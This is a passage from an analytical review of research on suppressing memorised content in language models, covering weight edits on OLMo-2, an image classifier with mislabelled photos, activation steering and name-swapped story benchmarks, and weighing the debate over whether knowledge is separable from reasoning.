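Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet on two sets of passages that OLMo-2 7B had memorised. The first set came from the model's pre-training data. They used half of these passages to train BalancedSubnet and choose the settings for the curvature edit, and tested both methods on the other half. The second set contained 512 historical quotations that neither method had used.

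| Measure | Original model | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Quotations recited at least 75% correctly | 100% | 79.0% | 23.8% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 |

Both methods worked on passages like those on BalancedSubnet's list, but only the curvature edit removed most of the quotations. This suggests that many memories share a recognisable kind of component, and that a developer can suppress them without knowing what was memorised.

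Curvature may not be essential. The researchers also tried a simpler cut, which ranks the parts of a matrix by size and ignores the loss. It left 17.5% of the quotations, with a slightly lower perplexity of 22.5. On the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage over the simpler cut, leaving 27.7% of the quotations compared with 39.6%. But BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three on this model, so the curvature edit's advantage in perplexity did not hold for both models.

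The edit also made the 7-billion-parameter model worse at predicting text in general, raising its perplexity by a fifth. That is a substantial loss for a method meant to preserve general ability.

Some memories partly survived. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average length of text recited exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the suppressed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

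### Which abilities survived

On other tasks, the edited model kept 3% to 16% of its original accuracy on pure recall, 66% to 74% on arithmetic-heavy mathematics, and 74% to 86% on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It kept 93% to 99% when the prompt supplied the relevant text, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. The table gives some of the individual scores.

| Task | Original model | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
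|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with a source in the prompt | 76.0% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Working out the order of three objects | 56.4% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Working out the order of seven objects | 32.8% | 36.0% | 30.4% |

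Logical reasoning seems to have mostly survived the edit, but the gains in logic are too small to show that forgetting improves reasoning. The true-or-false test has 250 questions, so a gain of 4.8 points is 12 more correct answers. The edited model did better on problems with three objects but worse on those with seven, and its average over the 27 tasks in this collection fell from 49.9% to 47.5%.

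Arithmetic suffered most among the tasks that were not pure recall. In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same working as the original, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It still knew how to solve the problem but could no longer add reliably.

One possible explanation is that a model of this size has memorised many sums. Another is that it calculates them with precise mechanisms that little other text uses. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which is right. If the second is correct, arithmetic is like the rare skill in the example with 1,000 training examples, and the edit removed a general ability because few examples depend on it.

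An edit that deletes whatever a model rarely uses could harm its performance on unfamiliar inputs, because the mechanisms those inputs require may be the ones that ordinary text seldom uses. A procedure for arithmetic in base 9, for instance, would hardly affect the average loss on web text. Larger models seem to learn more of these rare rules, and such an edit could undo that advantage.

Some facts also survived better than others. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest relation, a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the result resembles the model Karpathy wanted, which keeps a basic curriculum and loses the esoteric material.

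It also suggests that the edit would leave intact the content models are most likely to recite, such as famous riddles, because that content appears in so many documents. The edited model still completed the opening of the United States Constitution and the sentence about the quick brown fox. However, it no longer continued the witches' chant from *Macbeth* correctly, and repeated "toil and trouble" instead.

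That last reply is a single example, but it is some evidence against premise 4. If loops were a sign of too much memorisation, removing the next line of the chant should not have produced one. The reply fits better with the finding that models repeat themselves when they run out of facts.

### Images with wrong labels

The edit worked best on an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter network on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that the network could fit only by memorising them.

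| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels given | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Correct labels given for the mislabelled photographs | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new photographs | 67.0% | 71.7% |

This is good evidence for premise 3. The network had a general method that could classify most of the mislabelled photographs, but the stored labels had overridden it. Removing those labels also improved performance on photographs the network had never seen, whereas deleting planted errors from the small number model had not improved its performance on unseen inputs. A network trained without any random labels still did better, at 77.2%.

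*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this situation, in which some input features act like a barcode. They do not help predict the right answer in general, but they happen to coincide with wrong labels in the training data, so a model can use them to fit those labels. Removing such uninformative directions after training can reduce errors on new cases. The paper also cautions that such edits cannot delete specific pieces of information, so they would not help a developer who had to remove one person's details.

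The image experiment shows that removing bad memories helps, but most of what language models memorise is not deliberately wrong. Feldman argued that a stored fact or an unusual example can be the best available guide to a rare case. The experiment also used new photographs from the same source as the training photographs, so it does not show that the network performed better under a distribution shift.

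### Whether anyone tested shifted inputs

Merullo and colleagues' study does not compare familiar questions with altered versions of them. The closest test uses Boar Etruscan, an invented language rather like pig Latin, and the model has to apply rules given in the prompt. Such words are unusual in training text, but the task has no familiar answer that the model could repeat by mistake and no ordinary version for comparison.

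The historical quotations are not shifted inputs either. They were new to the editing methods, but the model had memorised them.

The preserved logic scores do not show how the edit affects altered problems. Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary riddles both before and after an edit, and 50% of altered ones before it. Its score on altered riddles could rise to 60% because it no longer recites the original answers, or fall to 40% because it has lost a rare skill. A benchmark of ordinary riddles would not detect either change.

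The missing experiment would test OLMo-2 on altered riddles before and after the edit. This would not be difficult, because the model is public and Merullo and colleagues have published their code. Researchers would also need a control edit that raises perplexity by the same amount without targeting memorised content, because any damage to a model may change its answers.

### Steering a model while it answers

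A developer can also change the model's internal activity as it answers, without changing its weights, a technique called steering. The memorised content remains, but the model may rely on it less.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the running total inside a model just before it began to answer. They did this for questions that mostly required reasoning and for questions that mostly required recall, then subtracted one average from the other:

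reasoning direction = average state on reasoning questions − average state on recall questions

new state = old state + α × reasoning direction

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). With α = 0.1, a state of (1.5, 1.5) becomes (1.7, 1.4), which is slightly closer to the average for reasoning questions. A negative α moves the state in the opposite direction.

The researchers used positive values for reasoning questions and negative ones for recall questions, and tuned the strength on separate examples. The effect varied greatly between the four base models:

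| Model | School mathematics | Reasoning questions from a broad exam | Recall questions from the same exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% to 53.1% | 24.2% to 33.5% | 41.1% to 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.9% to 63.5% | 29.2% to 44.7% | 37.5% to 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1% to 36.2% | 20.8% to 21.7% | 37.8% to 43.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11.5% to 12.3% | 11.3% to 16.5% | 19.4% to 25.0% |

Some of these gains may come from correcting poor test conditions. OLMo-2 7B scored only 11.5% on the school problems here, compared with 67.5% in Merullo and colleagues' tests, so the set-up must have had a large effect. The researchers also report that steering raised accuracy from 0% to 21% on 184 questions where a model's internal state did not match the type of question. But they had chosen questions the model got wrong, so its score could not have fallen.

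In one question, Llama 3 8B had to say how fast a sound wave travels through air if its frequency is four times as high. The speed does not depend on the frequency, but the model calculated a quarter of the original speed. It gave the right answer after it was steered towards *recall*, so in this case it had relied too little on memory.

Hong and colleagues also came closer to testing shifted inputs than the editing studies did. They used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the school problems. Steering the models towards reasoning improved scores on both the original and the changed problems. Steering them away from it lowered scores more on the changed problems, and steering them away only slightly produced a small improvement on the originals. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the original problems in training and partly remembered the answers.

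This is encouraging evidence that steering can improve performance when a familiar problem changes, but it does not show whether steering would stop a model from using the familiar method when that method is wrong. The researchers also had to know which questions called for reasoning, and users' questions are not labelled that way.

Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, tried to make the choice automatic with a method called Dynamic Mode Steering. A small classifier, or probe, reads the model's internal activity and gives a memorisation score m between 0 and 1. The method then adds a vector that points from typical memorising activity towards typical generalising activity:

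new state = old state + α × m × (steering vector ÷ its length)

When m is close to 0, the model runs almost normally. When m is close to 1, it receives the full push. Compared with always taking the most likely token, the method improved Llama 3 on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.1% to 68.3% | 81.5% to 86.7% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 85.3% to 87.5% | 92.4% to 94.2% |
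| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.4% to 61.8% | 68.9% to 74.3% |

The probe may not detect memorisation, though. Its examples of generalisation came from GSM8K and its examples of memorisation from TruthfulQA, so it could have learned to distinguish mathematics from general-knowledge questions. Zhang also treated low variety across repeated answers as a sign of memorisation, but low variety does not distinguish recall from calculation.

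The 6.2-point rise in the smaller model's accuracy is also puzzling. If the probe classifies GSM8K problems as examples of generalisation, m should be near 0 on most of them, and steering should have little effect. Perhaps steering mainly affected the few problems with high probe scores, but Zhang does not report how the scores were distributed.

TruthfulQA also complicates the contrast between memory and generalisation. In Zhang's example, the ordinary model repeated the common belief that cracking one's knuckles can cause arthritis, and the steered model correctly denied it. The correct answer is a medical fact that the model must also have stored, so steering seems to have made the model give one stored claim instead of another.

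All these results come from familiar benchmarks. Zhang did not test altered problems, and found that steering too strongly made performance worse.

### Stories with the names changed

Researchers can also make memorised content harder to retrieve by changing the input. Jiang and Ferraro (2026) did this in *Beyond Math* with questions about characters in television series, films and novels. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on six benchmarks, one of which requires the model to identify the speaker in a dialogue.

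The researchers replaced the characters' names to make the scripts harder to recognise. Sheldon and Amy, for example, became Andrew and Sally, or Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. In a separate test with 200 passages from 40 works, using names from another culture was the most effective way to stop models from identifying the source.

Restricting recall in this way cut accuracy by up to 45.2%. Changing the names shifted people's accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the questions had not become much harder for them. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models had relied heavily on remembered text.

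They also kept the names and asked the models to identify speakers from relationships, events and personality, without recalling the lines. Accuracy fell by about 10%. A prompt that asked for direct recall barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the models were already using recall by default. But a prompt cannot guarantee that a model stops using its memory, so the smaller drop is weak evidence about how well the model can reason without recall.

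The results support premise 2, because the models depended on memories that no longer helped once the input changed. The results do not show that a model without those memories would do better. The new names made the memories harder to use, and performance fell.

That fall may have occurred because the models had little ability to understand the stories without recall, in which case deleting the scripts would not help. Alternatively, half-recognised scripts may have distracted the models from the evidence in the text, in which case deletion might help. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare models that had read the scripts in training with otherwise identical models that had not, testing both on the stories with changed names.

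### Is knowledge part of intelligence?

The main objection to Karpathy's proposal is that a model needs knowledge to think well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He accepts that storing unnecessary information takes computation, so a smaller model may be more practical for many tasks. But he doubts that knowledge tends to hinder a model, and he calls any such case a "Skill Issue", a failure to use the knowledge well.

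He thinks a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge would be much less capable in practice, as young people often are. He concludes that knowledge and varied context are integral to thinking, and so predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He also doubts that a billion parameters would be enough for a good conversation on any subject.

The curvature edit partly supports him. It was meant to suppress recitation, but it also damaged arithmetic and factual recall and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. People normally count arithmetic as an ability, so premise 5 fails for this edit if "general ability" includes arithmetic.

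But the results do not fit the strongest version of his objection, that knowledge and reasoning cannot be separated at all. The edit removed 84% to 97% of the measured recitation, while logical reasoning stayed close to its original level. The model could still answer most trivia questions when the prompt included the source. That favours Karpathy's idea of a model that looks up the facts it lacks, and a calculator could make up for some of the lost arithmetic.

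The edited model was still far from a cognitive core, since it had 7 billion parameters and kept at least 74% of its accuracy on factual questions. Its small loss of reasoning therefore does not show how much reasoning would remain if most of its knowledge were removed. Logic benchmarks also do not test the kind of thinking Mowshowitz has in mind, such as noticing that an idea from one subject applies to another.

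His explanation for the trouble with nanochat is also more specific than Karpathy's. He too has noticed that coding models keep making the same changes to match what they expect. He considers the expectation reasonable, since almost nobody writes their own version of the PyTorch component. The fault, he thinks, is that the models cannot override this expectation when told that this program is an exception.

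If he is right, developers should teach models to give more weight to the prompt, and could leave their memories intact. The steering results fit this view, because steering improved some answers without deleting anything, and one of the corrected answers needed more recall. The image classifier is the clearest counterexample, because deleting its memories uncovered correct answers and improved performance on new photographs. But those memories had deliberately been made wrong, whereas the habit that annoyed Karpathy is right for almost every other program.
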